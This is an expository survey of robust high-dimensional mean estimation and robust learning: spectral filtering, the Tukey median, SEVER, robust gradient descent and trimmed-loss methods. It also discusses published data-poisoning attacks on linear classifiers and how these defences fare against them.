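Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyse four methods that reweight points instead of deleting them, each of which computes one top eigenvector per step. If we know only that the variance is bounded, the error after enough steps is at most of order

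√(V/n) + σ√(log(1/α)/n) + σ√ε

where α is the acceptable probability of failure. The total variance V appears only in the sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows. With 10,000 coordinates and a million points, √(V/n) is 0.1, the same as σ√ε. This is the main theoretical advantage over clipped SGD, whose bound has V in a term that more data does not reduce.

The filter can do better than σ√ε if we know the clean covariance. Diakonikolas and Kane formalize this with a property they call stability. Suppose the clean variance is 1 in every direction. A clean sample is stable with radius δ if deleting any fraction ε of it leaves the mean within δ of the true mean and the variance in every direction within δ²/ε of 1. If the filter stops when the largest variance is 1 + λ, the error is at most of order δ + √(ελ). For Gaussian data, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.021 at ε = 1%. The filter can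 then set its limit on the largest variance at roughly 1.05, up to constants, and so act on much smaller excesses.

A limit that tight requires more data, because sampling noise alone can push the variance above it. The number of points needed rises from about d/ε to about d/ε², or from a million to 100 million for 10,000 coordinates and ε = 1%. The limit also requires knowing the covariance, since otherwise a 5% excess in some direction could be a feature of the clean data. Oliveira and colleagues note that for a general unknown covariance, filters and reweighting methods achieve an error no better than σ√ε, even if the tails are light. They add that lower bounds suggest efficient methods need on the order of d² samples to improve on this. This applies to gradients, because their covariance is unknown and changes as the model trains.

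The guarantee also fails before ε reaches one half. The reweighting methods try to minimize the largest variance while removing at most a set fraction of the total weight. This problem is not convex, because the mean depends on the weights. Oliveira and colleagues prove that the methods still end close to the true mean if the fraction is below one third. At one third or more, a method can get stuck at weights arbitrarily far from the best ones, and their experiments showed the failure at the same threshold.

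### Before the filter: the Tukey median

Statisticians had an estimator with dimension-free error for Gaussian data long before 2016, but no fast way to compute it. This estimator is the Tukey median, John Tukey's version of the median for vectors. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that a flat boundary through it can cut off, and the Tukey median is the deepest point.

For Gaussian data with variance 1, the true mean has depth ½, since every boundary through it splits the distribution evenly. Corrupting a fraction ε of the data leaves that depth at least ½ − ε. A point at a small distance t from the mean has a boundary that cuts off only about ½ − 0.4t of the clean data, and corruption can raise this to at most about ½ − 0.4t + ε. Such a point can be the deepest only if 0.4t is at most 2ε, so t is at most 5ε. With plenty of data, the Tukey median is within about 0.05 of the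 true mean at ε = 1%, in any number of dimensions.

The Tukey median is hard to compute because its definition involves every direction at once. For an arbitrary set of points, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the approximations from existing heuristics get worse as the dimension d rises. The computing time of the estimators of Huber's day grew exponentially with d, and *Introduction to Robust Statistics* quotes his suggestion that they "break down by failing to give a timely answer." For several decades, every known method was slow, had an error that grew with a power of d, or came with no guarantee.

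Two groups independently changed this in 2016. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) introduced the filter and a slower method that finds good weights by convex programming. For Gaussian data with known covariance, both methods reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε) in polynomial time. The filter uses a standard eigenvector calculation to find the direction of greatest variance, so it avoids the Tukey median's difficulty of having to examine all directions.

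The algorithm in Lai, Rao and Vempala's *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) uses variance differently. It first discards the extreme outliers, which leaves a total variance at most slightly above d. No direction has much less than its clean variance of 1, so at least half of the directions must have almost no excess. In those directions the ordinary average is already accurate. The algorithm keeps it there, projects the data onto the other half and repeats. With 10,000 coordinates this takes about 13 halvings. The errors lie in perpendicular directions, so their squares add and the total error grows by a factor of about √13 ≈ 3.6. In general the factor is √log d, which the filter avoids. The paper's results cover a wider range of distributions, including any with bounded fourth moments.

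The basic idea was somewhat older. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio removed outliers along the top eigenvector to learn linear classifiers from corrupted data. They used a hard cutoff, and their error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) extended the filter's guarantee to much weaker assumptions about the clean data and tested the filter on real and synthetic datasets.

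### From variance to higher moments

Hopkins and colleagues present the filter as one case of a general method of listing properties that clean data should have, testing for them, and using any failure to locate the points responsible. Variance is a fairly insensitive test. If 1% of the points lie 10 standard deviations out in one direction, the variance rises from 1 to about 2, still below a limit of 4. But the average fourth power of the deviations in that direction rises from 3, its value for Gaussian data, to about 100.

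*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends the tests to all polynomials up to a chosen degree. Variance corresponds to degree 2 and fourth moments to degree 4. The paper's algorithm, iterative polynomial filtering, also needs a reference sample of clean inputs, but not their labels. It considers the polynomials whose absolute value is small on average over the reference sample, and first deletes any training input on which one of them is implausibly large. Each round then works as follows.

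1. Find the polynomial with the largest total over the remaining training inputs.
2. If that total is small relative to the size of the clean sample, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cutoff that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least R times as often in the training data as in the reference sample, where R is a number the user chooses.
4. Delete the training inputs beyond the cutoff.

The reference sample gives an estimate of how many clean inputs lie above the cutoff, so at most about one in R of the inputs deleted in step 4 is clean. A suitable cutoff always exists. If the polynomial exceeded every cutoff less than R times as often on the training data as on the reference sample, its average over the training data would be less than about R times its small reference average, and the algorithm would have stopped at step 2. The spectral filter relies on similar reasoning, that an excessive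 average has to come from an excess of extreme points.

Klivans and colleagues use the algorithm to learn classifiers that label each input +1 or −1. An established method relies on some polynomial p being close to the true classifier, and looks for a polynomial that minimises the total absolute error on the training data. It copes with wrong labels, because changing a label adds at most 2 to the absolute error of p. Corrupted inputs are much more dangerous, because a polynomial that stays near ±1 on ordinary inputs can take a value in the millions on a distant one. A single planted input can therefore make p fit worse than a useless polynomial.

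The filter removes this danger without knowing p. On clean inputs p is close to ±1, so p² − 1 is close to zero on average and is among the polynomials the filter tests. After filtering, its average over the remaining data is also small, so inputs where |p| is above 2 can add little to the total error. Any other corrupted input adds at most 3. A more careful version of this argument gives a classifier whose error on clean data is at most 2ε + γ, where γ is a margin the user chooses. No method can guarantee less than 2ε in general.

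The result was surprising because researchers had widely believed that approximating a classifier by low-degree polynomials protected only against wrong labels. One example is a classifier that outputs +1 inside a region bounded by k hyperplanes, with Gaussian inputs. For a fixed γ, the best earlier algorithm with error proportional to ε took roughly d^(k⁶) time and had an error of up to 4ε + γ. The new algorithm takes roughly d^(log k) time and has an error of up to 2ε + γ.

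With stronger conditions on the polynomials, the same filter can handle data in which corrupted examples outnumber clean ones, as long as the adversary only adds examples. If the whole dataset is Q times as large as its clean part, and the best classifier of the chosen type misclassifies a fraction q of the whole dataset, the error on clean data is at most Qq + γ. For example, if two thirds of the examples are planted and q is 2%, the bound is 6% plus γ. This is consistent with the rule that the corrupted fraction must be below one half, because planted examples that contradict the clean ones increase q. If the planted two thirds all had the opposite labels, the best classifier would fit them and misclassify the clean third, so Qq would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

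These guarantees require much stronger assumptions and more computation than the spectral filter does. The user must be able to sample from the clean distribution of inputs, and that distribution must satisfy a tail condition, which Gaussians do. For the 2ε + γ guarantee, some classifier of the chosen type must also label every clean point correctly. The computation grows quickly because a polynomial of degree 4 in 10,000 variables has on the order of 10¹⁴ coefficients or more, while the direction of greatest variance used by the spectral filter has 10,000 coordinates.

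## SEVER: how it works, what it guarantees, and how it compared with simpler filters

The spectral filter cleans one fixed set of vectors, but training produces a new set of gradients every time the parameters change. SEVER therefore runs the filter only after training has finished, then retrains on the remaining examples.

### The algorithm

The user supplies σ and a training procedure, which Diakonikolas and colleagues call the learner. Any procedure works if it ends near a critical point, where no small change to the parameters lowers the average loss at a rate faster than some small γ. If the parameters are unconstrained, this means the average gradient has length at most γ. SEVER repeats the following steps.

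1. Run the learner on the remaining examples to get parameters w.
2. Compute each remaining example's gradient at w and subtract the average gradient from it.
3. Put these centred gradients into a matrix with one row per example and one column per parameter, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = (v·(∇fᵢ(w) − average gradient))².
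5. If the average score is at most 12σ², stop and return w.
6. Otherwise, draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every example whose score reaches it, and return to step 1.

The average score is the variance along v, so step 5 applies the filter's usual variance limit. The paper's pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof needs the version given here, in which both sides are variances.

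In linear regression, the gradient for example i is xᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ), the input multiplied by the residual, and the learner can solve directly for the w at which these gradients sum to zero. Take σ = 1 and the earlier dataset of 99 clean examples and one corrupted example at x = 100, for which the learner returns w ≈ −1.96. With one parameter there is only one direction, so the scores are the squared gradients, about 15.7 for each clean example and about 153,800 for the corrupted one. Their average is about 1,550, far above the limit of 12. The corrupted example has the highest score, so any cutoff removes it. The clean examples are kept unless the cutoff falls below 15.7, which happens about once in 10,000 draws. Retraining on the clean examples then gives w = 2, every gradient is zero, and the algorithm stops.

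It makes sense to wait until training finishes before filtering, because outliers can then keep the model at a bad w only if their gradients are large. Suppose the clean examples have an average gradient of length g at w. Training has stopped at w, so the average gradient over all the examples is close to zero, and the outliers must be cancelling the clean gradients. Because outliers are only a fraction ε of the data, their average gradient must have length about g/ε. As with the spectral filter, this adds about g²/ε to the variance, so limiting the variance to 12σ² keeps g to at most about σ√(12ε), or 0.35σ at ε = 1%.

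There are practical reasons too. A round of filtering takes more computation than a step of gradient descent. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that once they had permanently removed some outliers, few later rounds removed anything.

### What the theorem guarantees

SEVER's theorem assumes, as described earlier, that one large set of examples has well-behaved gradients at every allowed w. Under that assumption, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns a critical point of the expected loss on clean data, up to an error of

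γ + O(σ√ε)

where O(·) hides a constant factor. The number of parameters doesn't appear.

In the proof, if a round's average score is above the limit, the round removes at least as many outliers as clean examples on average, for the same reason as in the spectral filter. If the average score is below the limit, the average gradient over the remaining examples is close to the true average gradient. The learner has already made the gradient over the remaining examples small, so the true gradient is also small, which certifies the model.

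The constants in SEVER's guarantee are large. By the counting argument for the spectral filter, there is at most a one in ten chance that the remaining outliers and the deleted clean examples together ever exceed 10εn. At ε = 1%, this allows SEVER to delete almost a tenth of the clean data. In the worst case, the bounds from the previous section allow a true gradient of length up to about 0.8σ, eight times the floor of 0.1σ. The proof also requires at least two thirds of the data to remain, which limits ε to about 3%.

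The theorem holds for non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, but a critical point of such a loss can be a poor model. This can't happen with a convex loss, because if the loss falls at a rate of at most δ as we leave w towards the best parameters, a distance r away, it falls by at most rδ in total. The excess loss is therefore of order r(σ√ε + γ). The bound improves if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction. A small slope then implies that the minimum is close, and the excess loss is of order (εσ² + γ²)/ξ. Ignoring constants and γ, with σ = 1, ξ = 1, r = 10 and ε = 1%, the convex bound is 1 and the strongly convex bound is 0.01.

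In regression, σ depends on how far the model's parameters are from the true ones. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and the labels contain noise of variance s². At a distance δ from the true parameters, the clean gradients have a directional variance of 2δ² + s². A worse model therefore makes the clean gradients vary more, which makes outliers harder to detect. Diakonikolas and colleagues handle this by running SEVER several times, each time restricting the parameters to a smaller region around the latest answer. As long as ξ is large enough compared with √ε, the region's radius at least halves each time until the label noise becomes the main source of error.

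The paper's guarantee is weaker for the usual classification losses, the hinge loss used in support vector machines (SVMs) and the logistic loss. In both cases the best w can be arbitrarily long, so the proof restricts the search to a radius of r = ε^(−1/4), and the term rσ√ε becomes ε^(1/4). At ε = 1% this term is 0.32 before constants. That is large compared with the hinge loss of 1 for a model with w = 0, which makes no prediction.

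*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) proves a similar general lemma, that accurate gradient estimates lead to low excess loss, but notes that this approach does not necessarily give the best possible error. Diakonikolas and colleagues also say they would prefer an error closer to order ε than √ε, which would need a better mean estimator inside SEVER.

### Filtering at every step

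The obvious alternative to SEVER is to run a robust mean estimator on the gradients at every step of gradient descent and move the parameters against the estimate. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) developed this approach independently in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*. For contaminated data, they estimate the expected gradient with the halving algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala.

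Small errors in the gradients don't build up without limit when the loss is strongly convex and smooth (its gradient changes at a bounded rate). Prasad and colleagues prove that after t steps

distance from the best parameters ≤ κᵗ · (initial distance) + β/(1 − κ)

where κ < 1 is the factor by which each step shrinks the distance and β is the gradient error that remains even at the best parameters. With κ = ½, β = 0.1 and an initial distance of 10, ten steps bring the distance down to about 0.21, and almost all of that comes from β.

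For linear regression with plentiful data, the final error is of order √(ε log d), where the logarithm comes from the halving algorithm. The theorem also limits ε to the order of (smallest curvature / largest curvature)² / log d. If the loss is ten times more curved in some directions than in others, this limit is about a hundredth of what it would be with equal curvature in all directions. In the experiments, when ε was too high, the method stayed at its starting point.

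The theory behind this method assumes Huber contamination, which gives the adversary less power than SEVER's theory does. It also requires more data than SEVER's because it uses a fresh batch of examples for every step, although Prasad and colleagues regard the fresh batches as a device for the proof and expect that a more careful argument could avoid them.

They also give a way to choose ε, which SEVER's tests took as known. Ordinary validation doesn't work because the validation data contain outliers too, so they fit a model for each of several values of ε and compare the models in pairs, checking which one better predicts how often the data fall in the region where the two disagree most. On their synthetic regression data, the winner was about as accurate as a model fitted with the true ε.

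Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a version of step-by-step filtering in an appendix and explain why they prefer SEVER. A step of SGD takes little compute, but a robust estimate of the gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset. SEVER needs only a few complete training runs and can use existing optimised software for the problem. Momentum is a standard way to reduce the number of gradient steps, but *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (Marchis and Loh, 2025) finds that it saves only a constant factor here for smooth, strongly convex losses.

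### One clean set for every model

In exchange for speed, SEVER needs a stronger assumption than a method that starts again from the full dataset at each step. Such a method needs a suitable set of examples for each w, but these sets can differ. SEVER's deletions are permanent, so its theorem needs a single set that behaves well at every w. A clean example can have an ordinary gradient at one w and an extreme one at another, and if the clean data have heavy tails, we may have to leave out a different handful of clean examples at each w.

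Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show how much this assumption costs in data. Let L be the greatest possible distance between a clean example's gradient and the average gradient. Diakonikolas and colleagues had stated that about dL²/(εσ²) examples are enough to guarantee a single good set. Gao and colleagues found a mistake in the proof, a misapplied concentration inequality, and corrected the number to

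n of order dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴

up to logarithmic factors. Since L is a maximum and √V is a typical distance, L² has to be at least V. So the total variance, which is absent from SEVER's error bound, comes back in the number of examples required. In the example with 10,000 parameters and variance 1 in every direction, L is at least 100. At ε = 1% the original formula asks for about 10¹⁰ examples and the corrected one for about 10¹².

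L can also be infinite, as in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where both the inputs and the gradients they produce can be arbitrarily large. Diakonikolas and colleagues treat that case separately, using a sample size of order d⁵/ε², which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ examples for 500 parameters and ε = 1%.

Gao and colleagues avoid these requirements by filtering at every step. For convex losses, their algorithms reach an excess loss of order

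Dσ√ε + Dσ√(d/n)

up to logarithmic factors in the sampling term, where D is the diameter of the region of allowed parameters. The sampling term falls to the level of the contamination term at n of order d/ε, which is a million examples in the case above. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this by more than logarithmic factors.

One of the algorithms is plain gradient descent with a filtered gradient, and it still needs individual gradients to be bounded. The other rounds the current parameters to a fine grid before estimating the gradient, so it needs only the expected loss to be smooth. Because the grid has finitely many points, the proof needs a good set only at those points. Smoothness ensures that the gradient at the nearest grid point is close enough to the gradient at the current parameters. The algorithm can round each coordinate without storing the grid. If σ is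 unknown, a first run of the filter can estimate it to set the grid's spacing.

These step-by-step methods therefore have the best proven guarantee for spectral filtering. A truncation method that matched SEVER's theorem would still need far more data than is theoretically necessary. The case for using SEVER in practice depends on its experiments.

### The version in the experiments

The tested algorithm is simpler than the one in the theorem because it has no σ, random cutoff or stopping test. In each round it removes a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the highest spectral scores, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds. This is a form of trimming in which each example's score depends on the other examples' gradients.

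Diakonikolas and colleagues compared it with six baselines. Four of them follow the same procedure and remove the same number of examples, but use a different score:

- the distance of the input from the average input;
- the loss;
- the length of the gradient;
- the distance of the gradient from the average gradient.

These four differ from SEVER only in the score, so comparing them with SEVER isolates the effect of that choice. The last one is the closest to SEVER, but it measures the whole length of the centred gradient, while SEVER measures only the part along v. Of the other two baselines, one trained on all the data and the other, RANSAC, fitted models to many random subsamples and picked the best. The researchers reported the lowest test error among all of RANSAC's models, which favoured RANSAC.

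The models were ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large parameters) and a linear SVM. For regression, each filter removed ε/2 of the data in each of four rounds, so it removed about twice as many examples as there were outliers. For classification, the filters ran for two rounds on each class separately, and removed larger fractions when one class was small, in case all the outliers were in it. These settings all used the true ε, which a real user would have to guess.

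| Task and measure | Outliers | SEVER | Simpler methods | No outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity, mean squared error | 10% | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 | 1.23 |
| Synthetic classification, test error | 1.5% | close to 5.8% | above 30% (trimming by loss) | 5.8% |
| Enron spam, test error | 1% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% | 3% |
| Enron spam, test error | 3% | 13.5% | higher | 3% |

The drug dataset had 3,084 training examples with 410 features each, used to predict a protein's activity. The outliers increased SEVER's error by 0.19 over the clean figure, compared with 0.28 for the best baseline and 1.10 for the worst. The best simple method was therefore fairly close to SEVER. SEVER beat the baselines only when outliers exceeded about 5.5% of the data, compared with about 1.5% on a synthetic regression task with 500 features. Above those thresholds, most baselines did worse than removing nothing,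 because they mainly deleted good examples and so increased the outliers' share of the remaining data.

With only a few added outliers, every method on the drug data had a lower error than ordinary training on the uncorrupted set. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a small number of natural outliers, which all the filters removed. This is mild evidence for using simpler filters when nobody is attacking the data.

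The gaps were much larger in classification. For the synthetic task, the researchers generated 56 attacks at each level of contamination. The table shows results for the attack that did the most damage to trimming by loss. Under the attack that did the most damage to SEVER, SEVER's error was at most 9.05%, below that of trimming by loss.

The Enron dataset has 4,137 training emails with 5,116 features each, and the researchers tried 96 settings of the attack. The figures at 1% contamination are each method's worst result, so they don't all come from the same attack. No single attack defeated all of the baselines, and the researchers did not test a combination of baselines, so several simple filters together might have done better.

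At 3% contamination, SEVER's error was at most 7% on 42 of 48 attacks, but it was much higher on the other six, up to 13.5%. This happened because the hinge loss and its gradient are zero for any example that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. After the first training run, some outliers met this condition and so had a score of zero. Once SEVER had removed the other outliers, the boundary moved, and the model misclassified the remaining ones. They then began to influence the model and had high scores, but SEVER had already finished its two rounds and didn't remove them. With a third round, the error on all six attacks was at most 7.4%.

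The researchers made the repair after seeing the test errors, which a user wouldn't have. The algorithm in the theorem is less prone to this problem because it continues until the gradients at the current model pass the variance test. Outliers that still have zero gradients at that point don't influence the model it returns.

### Why the outliers looked ordinary

For the regression tasks, Diakonikolas and colleagues designed outliers that pull the model towards w = 0, where it predicts zero for every input. We can work out how conspicuous these outliers must be on data like their synthetic set, which has 500 Gaussian features and label noise of standard deviation 0.1. Suppose the true parameter vector has length 1 and 10% of the data are outliers.

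At w = 0 a typical clean gradient has length 22, but the clean gradients point in many directions, so their average has length 1. The outliers can cancel that average with gradients of length 9, which is shorter than about 70% of the clean gradients. The outliers can also have small losses. A gradient is an input multiplied by a residual, so an outlier whose input has the ordinary length of 22 needs a residual of only 0.4. Its loss is then 0.08, compared with an average of 0.5 for the clean examples. A filter that removes the largest inputs, losses or gradients will therefore remove clean examples and leave these outliers.

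The spectral score easily separates the outliers from the clean examples. The outliers all deviate in the same direction, where the variance is about 11, compared with about 1 in other directions. Each outlier has a score of 81, and only about 0.3% of the clean examples score higher. If SEVER removes the 5% of examples with the highest scores, nearly all of them are outliers.

The calculation also shows when filtering by gradient length is good enough. With fewer outliers, each one needs a longer gradient to have the same effect. At 2% contamination the required length is 49, which about 3% of the clean examples exceed. At 1% it is 99, and practically no clean example has a gradient that long. This is consistent with the results of Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose attacks on the synthetic data worked only from about 2%. They put the general limit for naive outlier removal at a contamination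 fraction of order 1/√d, which is about 4% for 500 parameters and 0.1% for a million.

The spam attacks came from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). The paper tested five data sanitisation defences, which remove anomalous examples before training, on linear classifiers. Each defence removed the most anomalous 5% of every class, using a different anomaly score: the distance to the class average, that distance measured along the line between the two class averages, the loss, the distance to the nearest neighbours, or the distance from the subspace that contains most of the inputs. By adding 3% of poisoned data, the attacks raised the error against each defence from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews.

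The fifth defence is easy to confuse with SEVER because both use a singular value decomposition. It applies the decomposition to the inputs and removes points that lie outside the main directions, whereas SEVER applies it to the gradients and removes points that lie far out along the top direction.

The attacks rely on coordination between poisoned examples. A poisoned example that would be conspicuous alone can pass a nearest-neighbour test if other poisoned examples are close to it. To give the poisoned examples a low loss, the attacker starts from a bad model that training could plausibly reach and chooses examples that this model fits well. If the attack succeeds, training ends near the bad model, where the poisoned examples have a lower loss than many clean ones. The attacker also has to control the inputs, since flipping labels alone was much less effective when Koh and colleagues tried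 it.

Some of Koh and colleagues' results favour trimming by loss. One attack, which required the poisoned examples to fit the bad model, reached 23.7% error on the spam data, but a similar attack without that requirement reached only 10.0% against trimming by loss. Trimming by loss was also the only one of the five defences that considerably reduced the damage when the defender used a different optimiser or loss function from the one the attacker had planned for. So an attacker has to predict the trained model fairly well to get past it. The attackers in these experiments were well placed to do that, because they knew the training procedure, the clean training data and the test set.

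Prasad and colleagues tested trimming by residual against their own method, robust gradient descent, with results similar to those above. The trimming algorithm, TORRENT, alternates between fitting a regression and keeping the (1 − ε)n examples with the smallest residuals. On synthetic data with 10% contamination, the errors of TORRENT and every other competing method grew with the dimension d, while the error of robust gradient descent did not. The outliers had a label of zero and inputs about d times as long as the clean ones. As in the x = 100 example, these inputs dominate the fit, so their residuals are small and TORRENT keeps them. A simple check on input length would have caught these outliers, but none of the competing methods included one. The test is therefore better evidence that trimming by residual is weak than that spectral methods are needed.

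Their test on photographs of faces is stronger evidence that robust gradient descent outperforms TORRENT. They covered up to 28% of each image's pixels with random blocks, then reconstructed the face as a combination of 20 standard images. The blocks corrupt only the pixel values, which corresponds to bad labels, and TORRENT has guarantees for that case. Robust gradient descent had an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.175 for TORRENT, 0.21 for ordinary least squares and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

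### How far the results reach

The SEVER experiments date from 2018 and used linear models with at most 5,116 parameters. None of the datasets is close to the size the theory requires. For the spam data at 1% contamination, even the optimal sample size, d/ε, is about 500,000 examples, more than 100 times the number available. The results are therefore evidence of how the score behaves in practice, but they don't test the theorem.

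The comparison also somewhat favours SEVER. Koh and colleagues built their attacks to get past five particular filters, and SEVER wasn't one of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues picked the attack settings that hurt SEVER most, for both regression and classification, but the attacks themselves were designed with other defences in mind. An attack built to keep the variance of the gradients low in every direction would be a fairer test.

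*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same point about a later attack, with experiments that include neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. SEVER greatly reduced the attack's effect, while a defence based on each example's estimated influence on the model did little. The paper suggests that an attack might need a special design to break SEVER, such as an explicit limit on the singular value. These results extend the evidence beyond linear models, though not to large neural networks. They aren't fully independent, because Gautam Kamath is also an author of the SEVER paper.

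SEVER may have more trouble with natural data than with clever attackers. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that it mainly assumes the clean gradients have a small top singular value. This seemed to hold on their datasets, but they note that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones. If the clean gradients have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others, σ² is 100, and the variance limit must be at least 100. The planted gradients of length 100 from the earlier example, which produced a variance of about 100 along their shared direction, would then pass. The tested version would first delete clean examples along the high-variance direction. When a few directions hold most of the variance, the effective rank is also low, so SEVER's theoretical advantage over truncation is small.

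For neural networks, the singular value decomposition is an obstacle because it requires so much computation. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (2021) cites this as a drawback of both SEVER and Prasad and colleagues' method. The paper's own algorithm avoids the decomposition by assuming that only the labels are corrupted, which gives the gradients a structure that a method requiring less computation can use.

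## Truncation by loss: discarding the examples a model fits worst

Trimming by loss retrains the model without the examples it currently fits worst. It did badly in the SEVER experiments, where attackers could choose inputs as well as labels. It does much better when only the labels can be wrong, and in that setting it is provably close to the best possible method for simple models.

### The trimmed loss

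The trimmed loss counts only the fraction 1 − ε of the examples that the model fits best, so training has to choose both the parameters w and the set S of examples to keep:

minimise Σ fᵢ(w) over i in S, where w is free and S is any set of (1 − ε)n examples

With squared loss, this is least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. According to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026), users typically keep 75% of the data, which lets the fit withstand up to 25% outliers.

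There are far too many sets to try them all, as in the search for a low-variance subset. Shen and Sanghavi note in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) that the exact problem is hard even for linear regression. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) solves it exactly by branch and bound, which rules out many sets at once but can still take exponential time. The usual approach is an approximation, which *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) traces to Legendre's 1805 work on least squares. Shen and Sanghavi's version, iterative trimmed loss minimisation, works as follows.

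1. Train on all the data.
2. Compute every example's loss and keep the (1 − ε)n examples with the smallest losses.
3. Retrain on those examples and return to step 2.

If retraining finds the best w for the current set, neither retraining nor reselecting the examples can increase the trimmed loss. There are finitely many sets, so the procedure eventually settles on one, though possibly a poor one. An example dropped in one round can return in the next, whereas SEVER's deletions are permanent.

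### Two rounds by hand

Suppose we fit the model y = w·x to ten examples with x = 1, 2, …, 10 and correct labels y = 2x, but someone has changed the labels at x = 3 and x = 10 to zero. With ε = 20%, each round keeps eight examples.

Training on all the examples gives w ≈ 1.43. The prediction is off by 14.3 at x = 10 and by 5.1 at x = 9, where the label is correct. It is off by only 4.3 at x = 3, where the label is wrong, so the first round drops x = 10 and x = 9. Retraining gives w ≈ 1.91. The prediction is now off by 0.8 at x = 9 and by 5.7 at x = 3, so the second round drops both wrong labels and restores x = 9. Retraining then gives w = 2 exactly.

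Next, suppose all the labels are correct but someone replaces the example at x = 10 with one at x = 100 and a label of zero. Training on everything gives w ≈ 0.055. The model's prediction is off by 5.5 on the corrupted example, and by 17.5 and 15.6 on the clean ones at x = 9 and x = 8. The first round drops those two clean examples and gives w ≈ 0.028. The second round drops the same two, so the procedure stops. It has removed only clean examples, and w is further from 2 than before.

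The procedure failed because of its starting value, not because of the trimmed loss. With the corrupted example left out, the loss is zero at w = 2, compared with 276 where the procedure stopped. Any starting value above about 0.15 would have led to the right answer. But the natural starting point is a model trained on all the data, and the corrupted example largely determines that model.

A check on the size of the inputs would catch x = 100, but with many features that check fails too. In the earlier example with 500 features, the outliers had inputs of ordinary length and unusually small losses.

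### Why wrong labels do less harm than wrong inputs

In linear regression, a wrong label on a clean input can enlarge the gradient only by creating a large residual, which trimming measures. A large input can enlarge the gradient even when the residual is small. At x = 100, changing w by 0.01 changes the prediction by 1, so the fitted line passes close to that example whatever its label. Statisticians call such an example a high-leverage point.

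Awasthi and colleagues derive a bound from this. They assume that the inputs have variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The noise in the clean labels has standard deviation s, and trimming stops at parameters a distance Δ from the true ones.

- Trimming drops at least as many examples as there are wrong labels. So for every wrong label that survives, it has dropped a clean example with a residual at least as large.
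- Clean residuals have a standard deviation of √(s² + Δ²), and even the worst fraction ε of them are typically only about √log(1/ε) times that. This also limits the residuals of the surviving wrong labels.
- The inputs that carry the wrong labels are clean, so along any one direction they too are typically at most about √log(1/ε) from zero.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the wrong labels together pull the fit with a strength of at most order

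ε · √log(1/ε) · √(s² + Δ²) · √log(1/ε) = ε log(1/ε) · √(s² + Δ²)

The clean examples pull back with a strength of about Δ, with an error of order sε log(1/ε) from the clean examples that trimming dropped. The two balance when Δ is of order sε log(1/ε), which is 0.046s at ε = 1%, ignoring constants. No method can do better than order sε, or 0.01s, against an adversary who can inspect the whole sample and change any εn labels.

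The version covered by the theorem differs slightly from the three steps above. It first discards the εn examples with the largest labels, starts from w = 0, and keeps (1 − 2ε)n examples in each round. It needs on the order of d/ε² examples, or five million for 500 parameters and ε = 1%. It may not find the smallest trimmed loss, but the theorem shows that any point where it can stop is close to the true parameters. If the inputs are corrupted, it can stop far from them, as in the example with x = 100.

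Earlier analyses were much less favourable. Shen and Sanghavi proved that each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters until it is of order s, but that limit doesn't shrink as ε decreases or with more data. In their simulations with very noisy labels, more data stopped helping beyond a point. This is consistent with both their limit and the newer theorem's sε log(1/ε), since neither depends on n.

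The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues also covers other generalised linear models, in which the distribution of the label depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. For these models, trimmed maximum likelihood drops the examples whose labels have the lowest probability under the current model. The error is again of order ε log(1/ε) for yes-or-no labels, and somewhat larger but still almost proportional to ε for counts.

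These rates look better than SEVER's σ√ε, but they require clean inputs with light tails.

When inputs may be corrupted too, Awasthi and colleagues rescale them so that the clean ones have variance 1 in every direction, run a spectral filter, and then trim by loss as before. After filtering, the remaining corrupted inputs cannot be large on average in any direction. The earlier proof used no other property of the inputs with wrong labels, so the error bound stays the same. In the example with 500 features and 10% outliers, the input variance before filtering would be more than 40 along the outliers' shared direction and about 1 in other directions.

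Under the contamination SEVER is built for, the guarantee for trimming by loss relies on a spectral filter. The filter runs only once, on the inputs, which takes much less computation than filtering gradients after every training run. But the user has to know the covariance of the clean inputs. It is also unclear what to filter in a neural network, where the nearest equivalent of the inputs is the output of the second-to-last layer, which changes throughout training.

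### How much clean inputs can help

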